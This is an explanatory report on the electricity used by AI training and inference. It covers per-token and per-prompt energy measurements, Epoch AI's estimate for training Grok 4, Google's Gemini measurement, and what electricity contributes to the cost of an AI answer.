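# The energy used by AI training and inference, and its effect on the cost and spread of AI services

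## How electricity enters the cost of an AI answer

AI services such as chatbots and coding assistants run on large models in data centres, where computers use electricity for every calculation. Some of that electricity goes to training, the computation that sets a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) before anyone uses it. The rest goes to inference, which is running the trained model to answer requests. A company trains a model once and then runs it for as long as customers send requests, so inference tends to take a larger share as use spreads. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that training took about 35% of the power that American AI servers drew in 2024, and that its share will fall to roughly 20% by 2030.

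The electricity cost of an AI answer depends on how much energy the chip uses, how much everything around the chip uses, and the price of electricity.

### Power and energy

A watt measures power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 10-watt bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour, and a 1,000-watt microwave oven uses the same amount in 36 seconds. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill, and a billion kilowatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for a country's electricity use. Laboratory measurements are often in joules. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, so 3,600 joules make a watt-hour.

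In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A 10-watt bulb uses that much in under four minutes. Ostrovsky puts the average American household's use at around 29,000 Wh a day, a steady draw of about 1,200 watts, so a household would have to send nearly 500 such messages a day to increase its consumption by 1%.

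An electricity meter measures energy, but generators, transformers and cables have to deliver power, the rate at which energy is used, whenever the customer needs it. A developer has to request that power from the grid operator long before the data centre opens. A data centre that drew one gigawatt (a billion watts) all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Smith and colleagues estimate that all data centres in the United States used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity.

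### From prompt to answer

Language models process text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 100-word message is about 130 tokens. The request goes to one or more accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, which process it in two stages.

In prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for every new token the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory again, along with the stored results. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, so it draws high power for a short time. Decode draws less power because those units are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory, but it takes one step for every token in the answer.

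In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) measured the energy used for input and output separately, running two small open models on an Nvidia A100 GPU. With efficient serving software, Llama-3.1 8B took 3.5 seconds and 1,005 joules (0.28 Wh) to process an input of about 112,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. More basic software used 7.6 times as much energy for the same task. At that input length, one output token took about 750 times as much energy as one input token, so generating about 110 words used as much electricity as processing the entire input. Ruf and Detyniecki conclude that input tokens remain negligible beside output tokens.

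Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, came to nearly the opposite view. They ran a larger model, Mistral-Small-2603, on two Nvidia H200 GPUs with inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, and fitted a formula for the energy E, in watt-hours, of a request with I input tokens and O output tokens:

E = 0.077 + (3.47 × 10⁻⁶)I + (9.97 × 10⁻¹¹)I² + (5.67 × 10⁻⁴)O + (8.59 × 10⁻⁹)IO

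The squared term comes from attention, the part of the computation that compares every input token with every other. The last term comes from generating the output, since each new token draws on a longer record when the input is longer. For an answer of 500 tokens, the formula gives 0.45 Wh with an input of 10,000 tokens and 5.9 Wh with an input of 200,000.

The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Under the Mistral formula, an output token still takes about 100 times as much energy as an input token when the input is 112,000 tokens long. But a request with 200,000 tokens in and 500 out has 400 input tokens for every output token, so prefill takes almost four fifths of the energy. The energy used by a short chatbot question therefore depends mainly on the length of the answer, while the input can matter more for an agent, a model that works through a task in many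 steps and rereads its own record as it goes.

Both sets of figures come from chips that served one request at a time. Commercial operators instead group requests into a batch, which the chip serves simultaneously. During decode, the chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for every answer in the batch. According to *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), memory limits decode at small batch sizes, whatever the size of the model, and only larger batches begin to make full use of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

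Batching can save a lot of energy, but the saving depends on the request. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that batches of 16 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 6.3 when each request had 512 tokens of context and a ten-token answer. With about 4,000 tokens of context, the factor was only 1.17, because requests in a batch cannot share the work of processing their inputs. Larger batches also tend to make each user wait longer, which limits how large an operator can make them.

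The same experiments show that figures for energy per token can be misleading. Customers pay by the token, but the chip uses energy for as long as the request lasts. When Vellaisamy and colleagues lengthened a small model's answers from 10 tokens to 512, energy per output token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, even though the energy used by the whole batch rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. The per-token figure fell because the fixed energy used for prefill was spread over more tokens.

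Operators can also avoid repeating prefill. If a request begins with text that the model has already processed, the system can load the stored results (a cache read). When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the feature in 2024, it reported that caching a 100,000-token prompt cut the wait for the first token from 11.5 seconds to 2.4. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* later listed cache reads at a tenth of the normal input price, and *Anthropic Claude Prompt Caching* (Cable, 2026) gives a twentieth for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The shorter wait suggests that the chip has much less to do, though the discounts are commercial decisions and do not measure energy.

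### Chips that wait

Operators keep models loaded on accelerators around the clock because loading a model takes time and users expect quick replies. A loaded accelerator draws power even when no requests arrive. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports the power draw of 756 GPUs at a university, recorded every second for 31 days. A GPU of a common type drew about 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive, compared with 35 watts with nothing loaded. The GPU's clock keeps running fast so that work can resume at once, and in a controlled test it had not slowed after 34 minutes.

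Some of this waste looks avoidable. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) traced an extra 26 to 67 watts per GPU to the open software session between program and chip, and found that the amount of memory in use made no measurable difference. Changing a single driver setting removed nearly all of the extra draw, with no measured delay on the two GPU types where Vadari checked for one. The remedies Lei and colleagues tried had larger drawbacks. Packing requests onto fewer GPUs cut energy use to 56% of its former level but increased response times for the slowest requests by 80% or more.

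Estimates of the share of serving energy used while machines wait for requests vary widely. Lei and colleagues found 48% for the university's own serving jobs, and between 7% and 65% when they replayed companies' request logs on their machines. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that idle machines account for about 10% of the energy of a typical text prompt at Google. Google has heavy traffic and moves models between machines as demand shifts, so the idle share would probably be higher for a smaller operator.

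Utilisation here means the average power drawn as a share of the power installed, and the research group Epoch AI uses 71% for a typical large AI data centre. Smith and colleagues use the word for computing work as a share of the maximum possible, and assume 80% for training servers and only 20% for inference servers by 2030. The two measures differ because an idle server does no work but still draws power. Suppose a server draws its full rated power when busy and, as Smith and colleagues assume, 20% of it when idle. If it is busy a fifth of the time, its average draw is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36% of its rated power, and it uses 44% of its energy while idle. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that the idle level might be as high as 50% in practice, but nobody has published enough measurements to settle the figure.

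### Where the power goes

GPUs use only part of a data center's power. From the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, all the computing equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole facility at peak needs 1.4 times the power of the computing equipment. Multiplying these ratios gives 2.44 watts at the site for each watt used by a GPU.

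| Use | Share of peak power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | about 41% |
| Rest of the server: ordinary processors, internal links, storage | about 22% |
| Network switches and management machines | about 9% |
| Cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting | about 29% |

Other sources attribute a larger share of the electricity to the chips. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites a range of 50% to 60% for the largest data centres from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts the servers' share at about 75% at large AI sites, whereas Epoch AI's multipliers imply 63%. Most of the gap probably comes from comparing a peak with an average.

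The multiplier of 1.4 is a version of power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues estimate that American sites serving AI have an average PUE of 1.145 over a whole year. Using that figure instead of 1.4 raises the GPUs' share to half and the servers' share to 77%, close to the other estimates.

PUE measures the efficiency of the building, not whether the computers do useful work. A hall of GPUs with models loaded but no requests to serve could have an excellent PUE.

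Any energy figure needs a system boundary, which defines the equipment whose energy is counted. Ruf and Detyniecki counted only the GPU, as did Krupp and colleagues. Elsworth and colleagues also counted the servers' ordinary processors and memory, idle machines, and cooling and power losses, but left out training, the external network and the user's own device. Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh includes a share of model development. Comparing these figures without adjusting for what each one covers can easily produce differences that have nothing to do with the models.

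### The electricity cost of one answer

The whole chain fits in one line:

electricity cost per answer = energy at the chip × overheads × price per kWh

"Overheads" is a single multiplier that covers all energy used outside the chip. In Google's measurement of its Gemini assistant, the accelerator chips used 0.14 Wh for the median text prompt, and overheads of 1.72 brought the total to 0.24 Wh, about what a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. Epoch AI's model of a data centre's yearly costs uses an average electricity price of 8.34 US cents per kWh. At that price, the 240 kWh needed for a million prompts costs about $20, or two thousandths of a cent per prompt.

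The 0.24 Wh figure already includes cooling and idle machines. Multiplying it by 2.44 would count those overheads twice and give a cost of $49, which is too high.

Cost rises in proportion to each factor, so doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of the million prompts from $20 to $40. The energy used per request can vary by much more than a factor of two. A million requests with 200,000 tokens in and 500 out, at 5.9 Wh each by the Mistral formula, would need about $490 of electricity before any overheads, although batching would presumably lower the figure in commercial use. Plain text takes so little energy to generate that the electricity data centres now use could produce more of it than all the world's adults could read in a year, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The agency expects demand to grow because of newer uses such as agents.

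### Price, availability and who pays

The grid may be unable to supply enough power where and when a new data centre needs it, at any ordinary price per kWh. Ostrovsky reports that a shortage of grid connections has held AI companies back and that many have turned to on-site generation, which means building power plants at the data centre for its own use, typically fuelled by natural gas.

The connections also have to be much larger than annual consumption alone would require. Smith and colleagues forecast that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of about 74 gigawatts. Operators want spare capacity for failures and maintenance, so their sites use only around half of the connection capacity they request. The forecast therefore implies 148 gigawatts of connections. An operator who could easily pay twice the price for electricity might still wait years for a connection.

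The cost can also fall on people who never use AI. If a utility has to build lines and power plants for a data centre, regulators decide how much the data centre pays and how much is added to other customers' bills. If the existing network has spare capacity, the extra sales can instead lower everyone's rates by spreading the network's fixed costs over more electricity. Ostrovsky notes that states with many data centres, including Virginia, often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

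According to the consultancy Stout, the Trump administration's position in its Ratepayer Protection Pledge is that large technology companies should arrange their own electricity supply and pay for all the power plants and grid upgrades it requires. If companies do this, household bills would be better protected, but the electricity used for an AI answer would cost somewhat more because the operator's price per kWh would have to cover the new plants and lines.

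## Training a frontier model: Grok 4 and the runs before it

Few developers publish the energy they use to train their largest models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), enough to supply about 29,000 average American households with electricity for a year. Newer models have followed, but Ostrovsky still used Grok 4 in July 2026 to illustrate the energy needed to train a frontier model, meaning one of the largest and most capable of its time.

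Ostrovsky compares the run to a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans. This sounds much smaller than the household comparison because the town's total includes petrol, heating fuel and industry, while the household figure covers only electricity used at home.

### How Epoch AI reached 310 GWh

xAI trained Grok 4 on Nvidia H100 GPUs at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI starts from 246 million H100-hours, an H100-hour being one such GPU running for an hour. It inferred that number from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. The rest is multiplication.

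| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 246 million hours at the H100's maximum power | 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| Other computing hardware | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and power losses | × 1.2 | 420 GWh |
| Average draw instead of peak | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch AI rounds the result to 310 GWh. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, provides a rough check on the overheads. It puts Colossus's peak power at around 150 megawatts (MW) with 100,000 GPUs, or 1,500 watts per GPU, compared with the 1,700 implied by Epoch AI's factors. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about 277 GWh.

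The number of GPU-hours is much less certain, and the energy estimate is proportional to it. Epoch AI says xAI's public statements are often vague. With 100,000 GPUs, the run would have taken about 102 days at an average of 128 MW. Colossus later doubled in size, and EPRI notes that nobody outside xAI knows how many GPUs were working when it trained Grok 4. Twice as many GPUs would have halved the time and doubled the power, so the energy would be the same.

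### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimates the cost of the run at $490 million, using two methods. One multiplies the GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20. The other adds the depreciation of purchased hardware during the run to the cost of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kWh. At those prices, the run's 310 GWh costs between $25 million and $62 million, or roughly 5% to 13% of the total. Neither method includes researchers' salaries, and adding them would lower electricity's share.

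The electricity would cost $26 million at 8.34 cents per kWh, Epoch AI's average price for a data centre. Doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of the run by about 5%. If the run took 102 days, the hardware cost about $4.5 million a day, so leaving it idle for six days would have cost as much as all the electricity. The cost of delay helps to explain why xAI brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a larger grid connection.

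Electricity's share of training costs is unlikely to change quickly unless electricity prices do. AI chips have been gaining about 40% a year in computation per watt and 30% in computation per dollar. Because these rates are close, a dollar's worth of AI hardware needs about as much power as a dollar's worth bought the year before. Electricity spending can still rise steeply without taking a larger part of the budget, since the total cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year, according to Cottier and colleagues (2024), cited by EPRI.

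### Earlier runs, measured and inferred

The best-known earlier figure is for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) calculated that the training used 1,287 megawatt-hours (MWh), or about 1.3 GWh. They multiplied 10,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs by 330 watts each, 14.8 days and a PUE of 1.10. OpenAI measured the 330 watts during training, and the figure includes the rest of the server.

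An international group of over a thousand researchers built BLOOM, an open model, on a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) estimates that training it used 433 MWh. That figure has a weaker basis than BLOOM's reputation for openness might suggest. Luccioni and her colleagues could not track power throughout the run, so they multiplied 1.08 million GPU-hours by the chip's rated maximum of 400 watts.

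Luccioni and colleagues directly measured the cluster's power draw, which was 200 kilowatts while training BLOOM: 109 for the training itself, 64 to keep the servers switched on, and 27 for networking, storage and cooling. They added 257 MWh to their energy estimate to cover the idle servers and this other equipment, for a total of 690 MWh. This probably counts some power twice, since a GPU's rated maximum already includes what it draws when idle. A steady 200 kilowatts over the 118 days of training would come to about 570 MWh.

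*OLMo* (2024), the paper on another open model, comes closer to a measurement. The model's developers recorded the power of one server every 25 milliseconds, averaged the readings over the whole run and multiplied by the number of servers. With a PUE of 1.1, they calculated 239 MWh for their 7-billion-parameter models. According to *LLaMA* (2023), Meta used rated power to calculate 2,638 MWh for developing its first Llama models.

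The error from using rated power instead of measured power depends on the chip. Patterson and colleagues found that V100 systems averaged 325 watts, a little above the GPU's own rating of 300. Google's TPU v3 averaged 283 watts against a rating of 450, so an estimate based on the rating would have been almost 60% too high.

According to EPRI, GPT-4 was trained on a 22 MW cluster, reportedly for 90 to 100 days. If the average draw was three quarters of the peak, as Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4, the run used 36 to 40 GWh.

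| Training run | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.3 GWh | Measured power per chip, multiplied up |
| BLOOM (2022) | 0.43 GWh for GPUs, about 0.6 to 0.7 for the cluster | Rated GPU power, with a measured cluster draw |
| First Llama family (2023) | 2.6 GWh | Rated GPU power |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 38 GWh | Inferred from reported cluster power and duration |
| OLMo 7B (2024) | 0.24 GWh | One server's measured power, multiplied up |
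| Grok 4 (2025) | 310 GWh | Inferred from estimated GPU-hours |

The evidence is weakest for the largest runs in the table, and outside estimates have been badly wrong before. In 2019 Strubell and colleagues estimated the energy Google had used in an automated search for a better model design. They assumed the search tested full-size models, but Google's researchers had used a small stand-in task to save time and money. According to Patterson and colleagues, the estimate was 18.7 times too high even for an organisation with average equipment. The Grok 4 figure is very unlikely to be wrong by that much, because the size of Colossus limits how many GPU-hours xAI could have used, but an error of a third in either direction would not be surprising.

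Parameter counts do not determine training energy either. Google's GShard had 619 billion parameters, over three times as many as GPT-3, but took only 24 MWh to train because it used a small fraction of them for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed around 3 MW of power to train its V3 model, which used about a tenth of the training computation of Meta's largest Llama 3 model and equals or beats it on standard tests.

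### Why power has doubled each year

EPRI finds that the power needed for frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 2.1 a year over the past 15 years. The report uses Epoch AI's data, so the two organisations' trends are not independent. It explains the growth with a simple ratio:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in duration × growth in hardware efficiency)

Computation per training run has grown about fourfold a year. Each year, runs have also become 26% longer and leading chips about 40% more energy-efficient, so the power needed per run should grow about 2.3-fold a year (4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4)).

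Spreading the same work over more days lowers the power a run needs, but not the energy it uses. Energy per run therefore grows faster than power, at 4 ÷ 1.4, or nearly threefold a year. GPT-3 and Grok 4, five years apart, fit both rates well. Energy rose about 240-fold between them, or threefold a year. If xAI used 100,000 GPUs, average power rose from 3.6 MW to 128 MW, almost exactly doubling each year.

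Developers cannot keep making training runs longer. Recent runs have lasted about 100 days, and one of more than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than a run that started later, with better chips and methods, and finished at the same time. EPRI therefore assumes that durations will grow by only 10% to 20% a year, which makes power demand rise faster than before. It projects that the largest run, which needed about 100 megawatts in early 2025, will need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The top of that range is over 1% of all American generating capacity.

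EPRI does not model whether the grid could deliver that much power, and it expects that fourfold annual growth in computation will almost certainly end by the 2030s. Cost might end it sooner. The Memphis cluster alone cost an estimated $7 billion, and at the same pace of growth a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions by 2030.

The evidence since then is consistent with the projection but too limited to confirm it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But EPRI had listed 1.2 gigawatts for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and only 0.3 gigawatts were running there by April. If the trend continues, Ostrovsky expects a frontier run to need about 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the 7 gigawatts of the largest American power plant. Developers could then split a run between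 sites, as Google has done for its Gemini models, though this makes the network harder to build and slows training somewhat.

### Experiments and discarded models

These figures cover only the training runs that produced a finished model, except Meta's, which covers the development of a family of models. Before a final run, developers train smaller models to compare designs and test mixtures of data, and they abandon attempts that fail. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes about 37% of the project's computing emissions to the final run, and the other 63% to intermediate runs, evaluation and similar work. All of that computing took place on the same supercomputer, so the energy shares should be similar.

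At commercial developers, the final run seems to be an even smaller part. Ostrovsky reports that it accounts for less than a quarter of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If xAI divided its spending similarly, the computing behind Grok 4 used more than 1.2 terawatt-hours. This estimate is loose because spending is only a proxy for energy, and because a company's experiments also contribute to later models, so attributing them all to one release would overstate its share.

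### Training energy per answer

A training run uses a fixed amount of energy, so the training energy per answer depends on how many answers the model gives before its developer replaces it. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates that a typical query with a 500-token answer takes 0.3 Wh. At that rate, the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 would generate about a trillion answers.

| Tokens written over the model's life | Answers | Final run, per answer | Final run and development, per answer |
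|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 20 billion | 15.5 Wh | 62 Wh |
| 100 trillion | 200 billion | 1.6 Wh | 6.2 Wh |
| 500 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.31 Wh | 1.2 Wh |
| 5,000 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.03 Wh | 0.12 Wh |

The last column assumes that all development, including the final run, takes four times the energy of the final run.

A service with a billion weekly users, roughly what ChatGPT had in June 2026, would give a trillion answers in a year if each user asked 20 questions a week. If 20 million users asked at the same rate, the final training run would add about 15 Wh to each answer that year, some 50 times the energy used to generate it. Training therefore adds the most energy per answer when a model has few users or its developer retires it after a few months.

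BLOOM is an extreme case of training using more energy than serving. Luccioni and colleagues ran it as a public service for 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 Wh per request. At that rate, serving would have taken 23 years to use the 433 MWh that training used.

The electricity cost per answer remains small even when training accounts for most of the energy. At 8.34 cents per kWh, 15.5 Wh costs about an eighth of a cent. The electricity for the final run costs less than three thousandths of a cent per answer when spread over a trillion answers.

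### Does inference take 90% of the energy?

Research papers often state that inference accounts for 90% of AI's energy use. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of more than 90% and credits a 2019 report by Hutt, Viswanathan and Nadolski of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly 90% of energy over a model's lifetime and also credits AWS.

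AWS's public statements from that period are about money. Amazon (2018) said that customers spent nine dollars on inference for every dollar on training. A year later, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update* announced a service built on its own inference chips and said customers had reported that inference could account for "up to 90%" of their machine learning costs. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, put the share at 80% to 90%, according to CRN's *AWS Launches New EC2 Arm-Based, Machine-Learning Inference Instances*. An AWS product page still describes the 90% as a share of infrastructure spending.

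The wording had already shifted by 2021, when Patterson and colleagues cited AWS for the claim that inference made up 90% of machine learning "demand" in the cloud, then used a 90% to 10% energy split as a hypothetical example. Later papers state the 90% energy share as a finding.

Inference's share of cost can differ considerably from its share of energy. Customers pay for a rented GPU whether or not it is busy, and during inference it is often idle. The servers running BLOOM drew an average of 104 watts per GPU. The GPUs were rated for a maximum of 400 watts, and training kept them close to full use. If inference took 90% of the GPU-hours at 104 watts, and training took the rest at 400, inference would use only 70% of the energy. For busier services, the share would be closer to 90%. The AWS customers of 2019 were also running programs for tasks such as fraud detection and speech recognition,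 and most were not training frontier language models.

Few figures come from AI developers themselves, and those figures measure different things. EPRI collected three of them, which appear below with Smith and colleagues' assumptions about American AI servers.

| Whose computing | What the share measures | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Google, three years to about 2022 | Energy for machine learning | 60% |
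| Facebook, 2022 | Power capacity for AI | 70% |
| OpenAI, 2024 (projected) | Spending on computing, including research | 33% |
| American AI servers, 2024 | Power (assumed) | about 65% |
| American AI servers, 2030 | Power (assumed) | about 80% |

The OpenAI figure rises to 40% when research is excluded, and it is also a share of spending. EPRI also cites a theoretical argument by Erdil (2024) that a developer should use similar amounts of computation for training and inference, because extra training can reduce the computation needed to run a model or make the model more capable for the same amount. A company with more users would then have a reason to train more too, so inference would not crowd out training while models are still growing.

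Inference probably uses somewhat more than half of AI's energy across the industry, and a smaller share at a company spending heavily on its next model. Inference's share could approach 90% if training runs stop growing while use continues to rise, or at a company that only runs models others trained.

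## One chatbot prompt: Google's measurement of Gemini

Most energy figures for large training runs are outside estimates, but Google has published its own measurement for inference. In August 2025, it reported that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, its chatbot service, used 0.24 Wh in May of that year. Elsworth and colleagues took the readings from machines that were serving the public, whereas most earlier studies had run open models on test machines or calculated energy use from chip specifications.

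### How Google measured it

The basic unit was a serving computer: a host tray with ordinary processors and memory, connected to one or more trays of accelerators. Google recorded the electricity that each tray drew through its power supply. Its engineers listed every model that works on Gemini Apps, including those that classify requests, rank answers or route a prompt to another model. They matched each model to its machines and tracked the machines' average power in each hour, how long the model occupied them, and how much of that time they sat idle. For each model, the calculation is:

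energy per prompt = (machine power × time allocated × PUE, summed over machines and hours) ÷ number of prompts

The allocated time includes idle time, so a machine waiting for traffic adds to the total. Each count ran for at least a day, so prompts still in progress at the start or end made no real difference. The method gives an average for each model. Google did not meter individual prompts, so the average does not show how energy use differs between a one-line question and a long document.

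To find the median, Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, lined up all the prompts in that order, and published the average of the model that served the middle prompt. For example, if one model averages 0.10 Wh and answers 40% of prompts, a second averages 0.24 Wh and answers 35%, and a third averages 2 Wh and answers 25%, the second model serves the middle prompt. The median is therefore 0.24 Wh, while the mean across all prompts is 0.62 Wh. The median would stay the same if the third model used ten times as much energy.

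| Component | Energy per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

Google also published a lower figure of 0.10 Wh to show what narrower methods would give. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), the company's summary, attributes this figure to counting only the active accelerators, but the table puts those at 0.14 Wh. According to the paper, the lower figure also comes only from the tenth of Google's data centres that used the least energy per prompt, to imitate a busy test bench. The equipment left out accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the 2.4-fold gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh, and the choice of sites accounts for a factor of 1.4.

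### A 33-fold fall in a year

Google reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. The 33-fold drop implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the electricity for a million such prompts would have cost $660, compared with $20 a year later.

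The paper lists several causes but does not give the contribution of each to the factor of 23. Gemini models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and they store numbers in shorter formats, so the chip has less data to move. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is quicker than writing them one by one. Google also produced the Gemini Flash models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Operators can also run smaller models in larger batches without making users wait longer.

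Distillation may explain why the fall was so steep. If the middle prompt moves from a large model to a small one, Google's median drops by the whole difference between the two models' averages. Users still get the saving, and Vahdat and Dean say the quality of answers improved over the year. But the factor of 33 does not mean that any one model became 33 times as efficient, and the median could rise again if people moved to models that reason at length. Vahdat and Dean warn that new models and changes in users' behaviour will alter the figure, which they say no independent party has verified.

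Energy use per AI task seems to have fallen across the industry too. The IEA found in April 2026 that it had dropped at least tenfold a year in recent years. Chips have improved by only 40% a year, so if the IEA is right, models and software must account for most of the fall. The agency adds that newer uses such as video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025 despite the savings.

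### What counts as a prompt

Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper never precisely defines a prompt. Mytton admires the paper's level of detail but also wanted percentiles and energy per token. Text accumulates over a conversation, so the model usually has more to process at the tenth message than at the first. Without token counts, nobody outside Google can tell whether 0.24 Wh corresponds to an answer of 100 words or 500.

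The figure covers only text prompts, not image or video generation. It also leaves out Google's other AI services, such as the AI answers in its search engine and the models it sells to businesses. Mytton asks whether the figure covers data centres that Google rents from other companies, which may be less efficient than its own.

Google excluded users' devices and the external network because it does not control them. But Epoch AI notes that a laptop uses more than 0.3 Wh in a few minutes, so reading a long answer may take more electricity than generating it.

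Training is the largest energy use that Google's figure excludes. Adding the energy for a training run the size of Grok 4's, even spread over a trillion answers, would more than double the figure. Someone deciding whether to send one more prompt can still reasonably ignore training, because that prompt requires no more of it, but an account of everything the service uses should include it.

AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) correctly objects that Google did not release its data, so nobody can check the results. The only partial remedy is to compare them with estimates independent of Google.

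### Four other estimates

Epoch AI published its estimate in February 2025, six months before Google's paper. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, used 100 billion parameters for each token and wrote 500 tokens per answer. At two calculations per parameter for each token, an answer takes 100 trillion calculations. An Nvidia H100 could do them in a tenth of a second at full speed, but Epoch AI assumed that it reaches only 10% of that speed when serving users, so the answer takes one second of chip time. With the rest of the server and the building included, each H100 draws up to 1,500 watts and averages about 70% of that, or 1,050 watts, so one second uses about 0.3 Wh.

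Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He gave the figure in brackets and did not explain how it was calculated. In Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, Sasha Luccioni, who led the BLOOM study, objects that a rigorous answer would have to give a range. Google's paper shares this weakness, as it also gives no range.

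Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, do give a range. All of them work for Microsoft, but they used open models and public data, so their results are not a disclosure about Microsoft's services. In simplified form, their formula is:

energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

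Tokens per second is the server's total output across all requests in a batch, and dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. For example, a server that draws 7.1 kW and generates 2,300 tokens a second would use 0.31 Wh for a 300-token answer at a PUE of 1.2. Oviedo and colleagues took processing speeds from Nvidia's tests and ran the formula with 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE. For three open models with over 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The version published in the journal *Joule* in 2026 has the same figures.

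Ostrovsky's July 2026 estimate of 0.6 Wh is based on roughly 100 trillion calculations per response, as is Epoch AI's estimate. The extra 0.3 Wh in Ostrovsky's estimate therefore probably comes from including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

| Source | Energy | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Measured average for the model serving the middle prompt, including idle machines |
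| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | Calculated for a 500-token answer from GPT-4o |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Simulated median for answers of about 300 tokens, without idle machines |
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | "Average" ChatGPT query, method unknown |
| Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh | 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development |

The first four figures agree more closely than their methods justify. When Oviedo and colleagues calculate totals, they multiply by 1.31 to account for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Doing the same to their median would raise it to about 0.41 Wh. Epoch AI says other reasonable assumptions would give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Still, Epoch AI could not have adjusted its estimate to match Altman's or Google's, because it published first. An ordinary text answer in 2025 very likely took a few tenths of a watt-hour.

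The remaining uncertainty makes little difference to the cost of a chatbot. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the electricity for a million answers costs between $13 (at 0.16 Wh per answer) and $50 (at 0.60 Wh).

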